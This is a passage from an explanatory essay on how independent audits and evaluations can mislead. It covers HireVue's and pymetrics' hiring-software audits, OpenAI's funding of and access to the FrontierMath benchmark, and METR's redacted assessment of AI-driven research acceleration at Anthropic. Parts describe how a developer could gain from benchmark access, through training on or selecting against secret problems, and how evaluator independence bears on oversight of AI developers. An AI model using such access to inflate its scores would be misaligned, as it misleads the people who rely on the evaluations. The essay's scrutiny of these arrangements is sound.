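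The audit covered a narrow question about one product, but ORCAA stated its answer in a broad sentence. HireVue quoted that sentence without the several paragraphs of qualifications that preceded it, and inserted its own company name. Most people who saw the announcement would never open an eight-page report, particularly one that came with a legal agreement. They heard only that Cathy O'Neil's firm had checked HireVue and found it fair.

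Press coverage could add to the effect. In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, Kahn (2021) wrote in Fortune that HireVue had set "an example other businesses should follow". He praised the company mainly for commissioning an audit, which ORCAA had also praised at the end of its report. ORCAA reposted Kahn's praise on its website, so the auditor gained from the publicity too.

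This can work without anyone lying. A good reputation is evidence of an auditor's honesty, but not of what the auditor examined. O'Neil's reputation could make people trust the sentence without making the audit any broader.

The audits that reach the public are also a selected group. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared she would find a problem their company could not fix. Companies with the most to hide may therefore never commission an audit, which would skew the sample even without opinion shopping. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, announced plans for further audits "to affirm the efficacy of our solutions", a phrase that implies a favorable result before the audits have taken place.

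### When nobody has heard of the evaluator

O'Neil's fame helped HireVue, but it also attracted scrutiny. Several publications compared the announcement with the report, which they might not have done for an obscure auditor. The risk to her reputation also gave O'Neil some reason to be careful, and an audit by an unknown firm has neither safeguard.

Suppose a rigorous auditor passes 90% of fair systems and 20% of unfair ones, so a fair system is 4.5 times as likely to pass as an unfair one. Now suppose the reader doesn't know the firm, and half of such firms are this rigorous while the other half pass everything. On average, these firms pass 95% of fair systems and 60% of unfair ones, so a fair system is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass. If the makers of unfair systems can also tell which firms are lenient and hire only those, every unfair system passes, and a pass is no evidence of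 fairness.

The proportions are invented, but people in the field have raised the worry behind them. Rumman Chowdhury, who then worked at Twitter and had founded an auditing company, told The Markup that there were only 10 to 20 reputable firms in the field. She said plenty of other people were willing to "make a nice looking website and call it a day". Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) warned in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that without common standards, outsiders can hardly verify claims that a system has been audited.

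"Independent" may mean only that the auditor is a separate company, which does not solve this problem. Companies can also keep using the word after they stop giving the details readers need to judge the work. When HireVue engaged another auditor in 2023, it said it had already commissioned "a number of independent audits", but it did not name O'Neil or mention the limits of her firm's work.

An unknown evaluator has to publish more detail than a well-known one, because readers can't rely on its reputation. It may still be excellent, since every good firm starts without a track record.

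### The pymetrics audit

Researchers at Northeastern University published far more about an audit of another hiring company in the same year. The start-up pymetrics had applicants play online games and recommended those who played like an employer's high-performing staff. It promised that every model it released met the four-fifths rule, a guideline American regulators use to spot possible discrimination. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a model recommends 60% of white applicants, for instance, it should recommend at least 48% of Black applicants.

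Christo Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University tested the promise in the summer of 2020. The university's contract and budget are online. pymetrics paid the university a research grant of $104,465 in three instalments. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues describe the payments as "up-front" in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, which is not quite right, since the last was due up to 30 days after the work ended. But no payment depended on the result, and the last was due a month before the deadline for the final report.

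The contract with pymetrics gave the university full editorial control. The company had 30 days to review a draft, ask for the removal of proprietary information and begin fixing any faults, but it could not change the findings or stop their publication. It could distribute the final report only in full and unedited. Apart from an initial press release, it needed permission to use the university's name in publicity. ORCAA disclosed no comparable rights over HireVue's announcement.

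The two sides agreed on the scope before the work began, but the auditors kept their specific tests secret. They had access to source code, material from seven completed projects for clients, and the full data for one of those projects. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues set out five questions and their answers in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? It did.
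- Did the models use race or gender as an input? They did not.
- Could a client get a biased model released by supplying manipulated data? The auditors tried to do this and failed.
- Could a careless or malicious employee release one? The software would have allowed it, but pymetrics required a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.
- Did the treatment of missing data distort the bias test? Some groups had more missing data than others, but filling the gaps by other methods made little difference.

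The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of limitations. Engler judged the work much more thorough than ORCAA's but noted that it gave no bias statistics for the finished models. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity offers a certification course for AI auditors, told HR Brew (2022) that neither company had received a real audit and called such work "a consulting gig".

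There were more specific reasons for doubt. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper, although the auditors stated that these colleagues had not altered the methods or results, and the auditors alone wrote the separate final report. pymetrics itself randomly selected most of the client projects. The auditors had also agreed not to question its choice of fairness test or to examine combined groups such as Black women. They did not check whether the games predicted success at work, or what happened to real applicants once a model was in use.

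### What happened to the applicants

Five years later, other researchers were able to study those real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

Across all the applications, pymetrics' models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. This seemed to confirm the company's promise, but American guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, and pooling jobs can hide differences that cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

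When they separated the jobs, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed a statistically significant shortfall for Black applicants that broke the four-fifths rule. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and about 15% of applications. Such a shortfall can prompt an investigation, but it does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. The estimates exclude the roughly 60% of applicants who had not reported their race, and Bommasani and colleagues expect the true extent to be larger.

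This does not show that the Northeastern auditors made a mistake. They had confirmed that pymetrics tested its models on a reference group before release, and they warned that this group might not resemble the actual applicants. They were somewhat reassured that pymetrics tested again after release, but their audit did not cover that testing. Bommasani and colleagues did not establish why the models fell short, and some of their data fall outside the period the audit covered. Still, the auditors had good access, published terms and a right to publish, and they missed the result that mattered most to applicants because nobody had asked them to look for it.

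Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice. She said buyers who read that someone has audited a product tend to take the finding "at face value".

Audits of hiring software have since become more routine. HireVue hired DCI Consulting Group in 2023 to test its algorithms for bias by race and gender, and pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* describes a yearly audit by BABL AI under New York City's hiring-audit law. Bommasani and colleagues object that the city's guidance appears to let auditors pool results from different jobs and employers, a practice that hid the disparities at pymetrics.

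## OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark

Readers knew that the FrontierMath benchmark came from a non-profit, but not that OpenAI had paid for it. HireVue and pymetrics, by contrast, announced their audits themselves, so readers at least knew that the companies had arranged them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models. Epoch AI, a small research non-profit that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its hundreds of new problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days. A program checks the answers, which are usually large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of the problems.

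The problems had to stay secret because a model trained on the questions and answers can repeat the answers without being able to do the mathematics.

On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, in a broadcast. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reproduces a chart from the company's marketing that shows o3 scoring 25.2% on FrontierMath and the previous best model scoring 2.0%. About seven hours before the broadcast, Epoch had added a line to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". This was the first public sign of the connection, but it did not indicate that OpenAI owned the problems or could read the solutions. Few people seem to have noticed the line until January 2025, when a contractor on the project complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

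In the argument that followed, people conflated the complaints that Epoch had hidden the funding, that OpenAI could see the test, and that o3's score was inflated. The evidence for these complaints differs greatly.

### What OpenAI had bought

Later that month, Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. OpenAI could see every problem and every solution, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

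Epoch called this ownership typical of commissioned work. That may be true, but it is odd for a company to own a test that ranks it against its competitors.

It is still unclear how much OpenAI paid. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the size of most large grants to Epoch but not of OpenAI's payment. One reader of the LessWrong post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, but this is little more than a guess.

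### The hidden funding

Epoch accepted this complaint almost at once. Under the contract, it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied to the contractor that Epoch had made a mistake and "should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell its contributors.

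The contributors had particular reason to feel misled. They had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or use online editors, in case they leaked. Many took these precautions without knowing that an AI company already had the problems. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was funding the benchmark, but had not done so systematically or named the lab.

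The contract's confidentiality clause explains why Epoch did not name the sponsor to contributors, but not why many of them had heard nothing about the sponsorship. Epoch later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, as long as it did not say which. According to the contractor, nobody told them after 20 December either, when the name was public.

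Some contributors might have refused the work if they had known OpenAI was funding it. Several commenters on LessWrong thought contributors had wanted to help the world notice dangerous advances in AI and would not have wanted to give a leading developer a target. The contractor added that many people accept lower pay from a non-profit than they would from OpenAI.

Independence in appearance is judged from the standpoint of an observer who knows the relevant facts, and for six weeks OpenAI could prevent the public from learning them. Disclosure is one of the easiest safeguards to provide, but an evaluator can agree to give it up before the work begins. AEF-1 and other rules written since then ask evaluators to disclose such ties, so evaluators can cite them when a developer proposes a clause like this one.

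### Access to the problems

Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Commenters urged him to get the agreement in writing, but one contributing mathematician doubted this would help much, because outsiders had no obvious way to check whether OpenAI was complying.

A promise not to train on the problems also leaves a developer free to use them in choosing a model's design. The developer could run dozens of small experimental models on the benchmark and build its next product from whichever design scored best. Competitors could not do the same, because Epoch could not give them the problems.

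OpenAI denied doing either. Nat McAleese, who worked there, wrote that the company had not used the benchmark to develop o3 or the earlier model o1. He said OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it had fixed o3's training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. The contractor, who had passed on a rumour to the contrary, conceded that it was wrong if McAleese was telling the truth. McAleese's account is plausible because work on the problems apparently started only around September 2024. But it covers only o3 and o1, and OpenAI has had the problems for much longer while developing its later models.

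Epoch's answer was a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A much lower score on those problems than on the rest would suggest that a model had benefited from OpenAI's access. Besiroglu at first wrote as though this set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, then said that Epoch was still developing it and had not verified the 25% score.

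The economist Paul Romer thought the holdout set was worthless. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that OpenAI would still receive the questions and could pay mathematicians to answer them. Epoch later partly addressed this objection when it added Tier 4, a group of 50 much harder problems that OpenAI also funded. Epoch published two of these problems and withheld both the questions and the answers for 20 of the others from OpenAI.

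Epoch AI has since compared how well OpenAI's models do on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on those whose solutions it doesn't. The figures come from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solution | Solved, where Epoch withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
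| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, original set (Tiers 1–3) | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The Tier 4 results are reassuring, because a model that had memorised OpenAI's copy should have done better on the problems in it, and both models did worse. This inference assumes that the withheld problems are about as hard as the others. In the original set, scores were higher on the problems OpenAI could study, but the difference is not statistically significant. The lack of significance is only slightly reassuring, because so few solutions are withheld that the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on the problems OpenAI could study.

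No holdout set stays completely out of a developer's reach. Epoch has to send its questions to OpenAI's computers whenever it tests one of OpenAI's private models, and it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by typing them into the ChatGPT website. Once OpenAI has the questions, they stay secret only if it chooses not to look at them.

### The o3 score

The most damaging charge, that OpenAI inflated o3's score, has the least evidence behind it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and said that OpenAI had designed it to look closer to human-level AI than it was (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Glazer personally believed that the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its own tests.

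Romer found that last belief naive. He argued that scholars avoid lying because exposure would end their careers, but that a company racing to dominate a market may need a lie to last only until it has won. This is a serious objection to any argument that relies on reputation to keep people honest, including DeAngelo's about large audit firms. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently.

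This prediction failed. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch published its own result on 18 April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* gives the score as close to 10%. To many readers this looked like proof of exaggeration, and Gülen (2025) carried the headline *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

But Epoch and OpenAI had run quite different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and organise its work), it may have let the model compute for longer on each problem, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

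The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole difference in scores. OpenAI's score implies that o3 answered about 45 of 180 problems correctly. If the larger set included all 180, and o3 had failed all 110 additional problems, it would still have scored about 16%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different, smaller model tuned for chat and other products. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

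The 25% score from December may well have been accurate for a version of o3 that customers could not use, running with more computing power than they would get, but it was a poor guide to the product. Epoch's test can't settle whether the score was right, because Epoch took no part in the December test and measured a different model.

### Bansal and Maini's argument

In 2024, the machine-learning researchers Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini made a more general case against private test makers. Companies such as Scale AI keep their questions secret to stop developers from training on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the rankings. Some of these companies also sell training data to the developers they rank, which gives them a financial reason to please those developers.

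Bansal and Maini argued that a test company's rankings could be skewed even if everyone acted in good faith. To show this, they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the experts at two test companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two new models on 805 questions. Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that same model 49% of the time. A developer that buys data from a test company may therefore rise in its rankings just because the developer's models have learned the preferences of the company's experts. The experiment used AI judges, so it is only weak evidence of how large the effect would be with people.

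This second mechanism hardly applies to FrontierMath, because a program marks the answers and taste does not affect the score. The financial argument applies better, although Epoch's scoring shows no sign of favouring its customer, OpenAI. Epoch published a result for o3 that embarrassed OpenAI, and OpenAI still hired it for two further projects in 2026.

The contract gave OpenAI sole access to the problems and control over when the public would learn of its role. Neither advantage required anyone to adjust a score, so a reader who looked for bias only in the published results would have missed both.

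Secrecy also made errors in the problems harder to find, which affected everyone. In 2024 Epoch checked a sample of the problems and estimated that about 1 in 20 contained errors. In June 2026, after an AI-assisted review, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed. Mathematicians would surely have found many of these errors sooner had they been able to read the problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, so the errors do not seem to have favoured any one developer.

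### What changed, and the benchmark in late 2026

In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish such arrangements without waiting for complaints. It has largely done so. Its benchmark pages now state that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and Epoch lists its larger contracts with developers. When xAI paid it to test Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, though technical failures affected 8 of the 48 problems.

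The original benchmark can now barely distinguish the best models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. In the same launch material, OpenAI quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch calling the moment the end of one era and the start of another. As with HireVue, the evaluator's name helps sell the product, although Epoch's connection to OpenAI is now public.

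Epoch's newer tests rely much less on secrecy. Epoch launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in full in July 2026, after a pilot with a grant from Schmidt Sciences. It consists of questions that no mathematician had solved, so there are no answers for a developer to see in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch developed the set independently and is its sole owner. Anyone may buy the programs that check the solutions, and as of July OpenAI was the only buyer. A buyer has a real advantage because it can make many attempts and find out at once when one succeeds, but it still has to solve the problem.

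Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced another set in September, made up of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems come from a public website, so no developer has private access to them. However, this set will be useful for less time. In October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 problems at once, and later models may learn those solutions in training.

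## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Epoch's contract for FrontierMath prevented it from naming the company that had paid. In 2026 Anthropic gave much better terms to METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. METR took no payment and could publish its main conclusions. It could also tell readers when Anthropic had removed something, but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

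### The pledge and the terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes its passage about evaluators. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "such as METR" continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared the idea to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to it whatever its competitors did.

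Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's assessment had begun. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive information.

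Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information would help criminals or competitors if Anthropic published it, so evaluators examine it instead and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also requires evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models, to own no shares in the company they evaluate, and not to depend on it financially or operationally. These requirements are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

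METR began its eleven-week assessment on 12 August, before Amodei's essay, and published its findings in two reports on 5 November. Nine of the eleven weeks were over by 15 October, so the reports were not the first product of the October terms. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

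Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

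### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of AI. If each generation of models helps to build the next one faster, people will have less and less time to notice and respond to dangers. Outsiders can see when Anthropic releases a model and how well it scores, but only Anthropic knows what its unreleased models can do, how much computing power it uses to train them, and how much of the work its staff now hand to AI.

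The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The result depends a good deal on the method of comparison.

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the same analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
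| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. METR offered two explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the overall judgement to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which implies that some did not share it. The judgement also applies only to well-specified tasks. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

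METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic has doubled its speed, it would be working at 1.2 times its original speed without AI. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, though it thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

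These findings are careful, but their very wide margins of uncertainty are easily lost in summary. AP (2026), for example, reported the same day that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to "an independent monitoring group".

### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's (2026) summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

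In August, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had become less confident of this, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

METR was able to read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic expressed even less certainty. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to do its own calculations, which put one of the company's leading indicators at 1.97 times the earlier speed. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

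METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then.

Part of the disagreement may come from the two sides using different comparisons. According to Benzinga, Anthropic's August claim was that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The threshold, as Cotra summarises it, compares present progress with past progress. In the example above, Anthropic works twice as fast as it used to but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2 divided by 1.2). A company in that position could truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed, even though it had met the first condition of its own threshold. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, also differs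 slightly from the policy's. If AI was already helping during those months, the true acceleration since the time before AI is larger than METR's figure.

Whatever the right number is, the public would probably not have learned how close Anthropic's private estimate was to two if METR had not seen it. Anthropic had the right to remove private details from METR's reports but apparently left these in, which counts in its favour.

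The reports came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cotra notes that in the same week, Anthropic said in its filing for the sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She concluded from METR's report that it already had. It is unclear which answer suited Anthropic better. Anthropic can expect awkward questions if it crosses its own warning threshold, but investors may like to hear that its products are improving twice as fast as before. METR's headline finding also supported Amodei's argument in his September essay, which made AI-driven acceleration his first concern. The disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of METR's independence than it would be if Anthropic had clearly wanted the opposite result.

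An earlier dispute is better evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought proved little because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR added that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

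METR also handled the revisions well. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it wrote a second review to fit the corrected version. It published both reviews and told readers to rely on the first, though an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have published only the second.

In both reviews, METR still agreed with Anthropic's most important conclusion, that the risk was low. METR may well have been right. But criticising a company's reasoning is easier than telling it that a model it depends on is dangerous, and METR did not have to do the latter in either review.

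### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with an account of the redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

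Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This could reflect a safety concern, particularly as its chief executive has just asked the industry to slow down. It could equally reflect a wish to protect ordinary trade secrets. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was removed for each reason.

METR's right to describe the gaps is valuable because readers would otherwise have assumed that METR had relied only on the published evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of statement. The redactions seem to have been unusually heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none of the companies had withheld anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

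The gaps matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what the conflicting evidence shows, whereas with a single clear measurement they would only have to trust METR to report it correctly.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra had explained why this is a problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she accepted that outside scientists will usually have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but argued that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions rather than trust the evaluator's judgement. She also thought that publishing the evidence would show which evaluators were competent and make it harder for companies to get away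 with hiring overly friendly ones. She said that a careful reader's interpretation of METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI would be about as good as hers. This was not true of the November report, which Cotra herself could read only in redacted form.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's report had persuaded many people to expect very advanced AI sooner. He found its conclusions consistent with the companies' own statements and with the progress he could see. This is a reasonable way to check a report with missing evidence, but it is partly circular because one of those companies was Anthropic, which METR was assessing.

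Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Her company had an interest, since it was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. But the redactions prevent others from repeating METR's assessment. The nearest equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks would be a second evaluator with the same access, who could check whether METR had interpreted the evidence fairly.

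METR also accepted weaker terms from Anthropic in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release and wrote a summary for the model's system card. METR (2026) disclosed that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could "review and edit the text" of its draft. METR signed off on the final version. This gave Anthropic some editorial control, whereas the November terms gave it only a right to redact. METR had access to the model through an interface for ten business days and used five tasks in its capability tests. It warned that its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold.

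### The case against METR's independence

Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, published the fullest attack on the arrangement on 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced the terms. Gyges argued that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss, and accused Amodei of lying when he compared METR to a bank regulator.

METR disclosed in a report that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the closeness. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw, and so might one whose managers had a similar history with the client's managers. Gyges expects that METR would probably have to decline the work by that standard.

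Gyges also points to Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work. He used to run the foundation that funded METR's parent organisation, and the foundation's main donors are investors in Anthropic. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that the same foundation funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

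Social ties are harder to deal with than money. An evaluator can refuse a fee, but in a field this small, the people who understand the work have often shared offices, employers and friends. The effect of these ties is also likely to be subtler than that of a bribe. Someone who likes and respects a company's staff will tend to believe their explanations, and METR had such explanations available when it interpreted a lot of ambiguous evidence. Friendship may occasionally help, since employees may be franker with someone they know. But under the test of appearance, an informed outsider would have good reason to object to these ties.

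The disclosure was honest but general. Readers learned that "some" staff had ties, but not whether these included the people who assessed Anthropic, or how close the ties were. METR's website summarises its conflict-of-interest policy as a commitment to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. To apply this policy to a particular report, a reader needs to know about the evaluators who worked on it.

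METR's funding rules answer part of the criticism. It runs on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations made by or at the direction of frontier companies' employees. But it accepts free tokens, the main product these companies sell. Gyges estimates that METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling them, but grants that it would never do so. The tokens matter less when METR uses them to test the company that supplied them, because they are then simply a form of access. METR also uses them for its own research and engineering, where they replace something it would otherwise have to buy.

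The argument about size is partly convincing. Gyges put Anthropic's staff at several thousand and METR's at about 35, only a small fraction of whom evaluate models. METR's website lists 27 people as technical staff, so the fraction may be larger than Gyges supposed. A small team can answer one well-defined question, such as how fast a company is improving its models, if the company gives it the right data. But Amodei promised much more than that. Six people cannot check whether a company of that size keeps all its safety commitments, or notice most of the times it breaks them.

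Gyges treats METR's lack of authority as the least of the objections, but it may be the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors work for a government and can't be sent away by the bank, whereas METR was at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges argues that METR's staff must know they could lose their access if they became a nuisance. Gyges would have preferred a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight beyond a right to publish.

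Access matters a great deal to METR. METR's *Updates* lists six earlier reviews and tests of Anthropic's models, reports or systems in the thirteen months before November. METR has also worked with four other developers, which gives it some protection if any one developer drops it, and it has a reputation to protect with donors and researchers. Neither of these gives it any power over Anthropic, which can ignore its advice, restrict its access or stop inviting it.

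METR has never really claimed such power. In an earlier public clarification, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, and gave priority to developing methods that governments or other auditors could use. METR's role has grown since then, but its description of itself was closer to Gyges's than to Amodei's. Gyges fairly blamed METR for failing to correct Amodei's comparison, because it gave the public an exaggerated idea of what METR could do, and METR benefits from that.

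The accusation that the arrangement was an attempt to evade oversight looks weaker after November. Anthropic let in an organisation that had already publicly criticised its February report, and METR then revealed how the August report differed from the private version. Gyges wrote before either November report appeared. But the objection that METR is no substitute for a regulator still stands, because it did not depend on how METR behaved.

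### Accenture, the paid evaluator

Anthropic's other large arrangement is with Accenture, one of the world's biggest consulting firms, which it named as an embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty is to test models, attack them as a hostile user would, assess whether they behave as intended, and check their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, though this figure is not the price of the evaluations.

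Anthropic and Accenture have several commercial ties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI.

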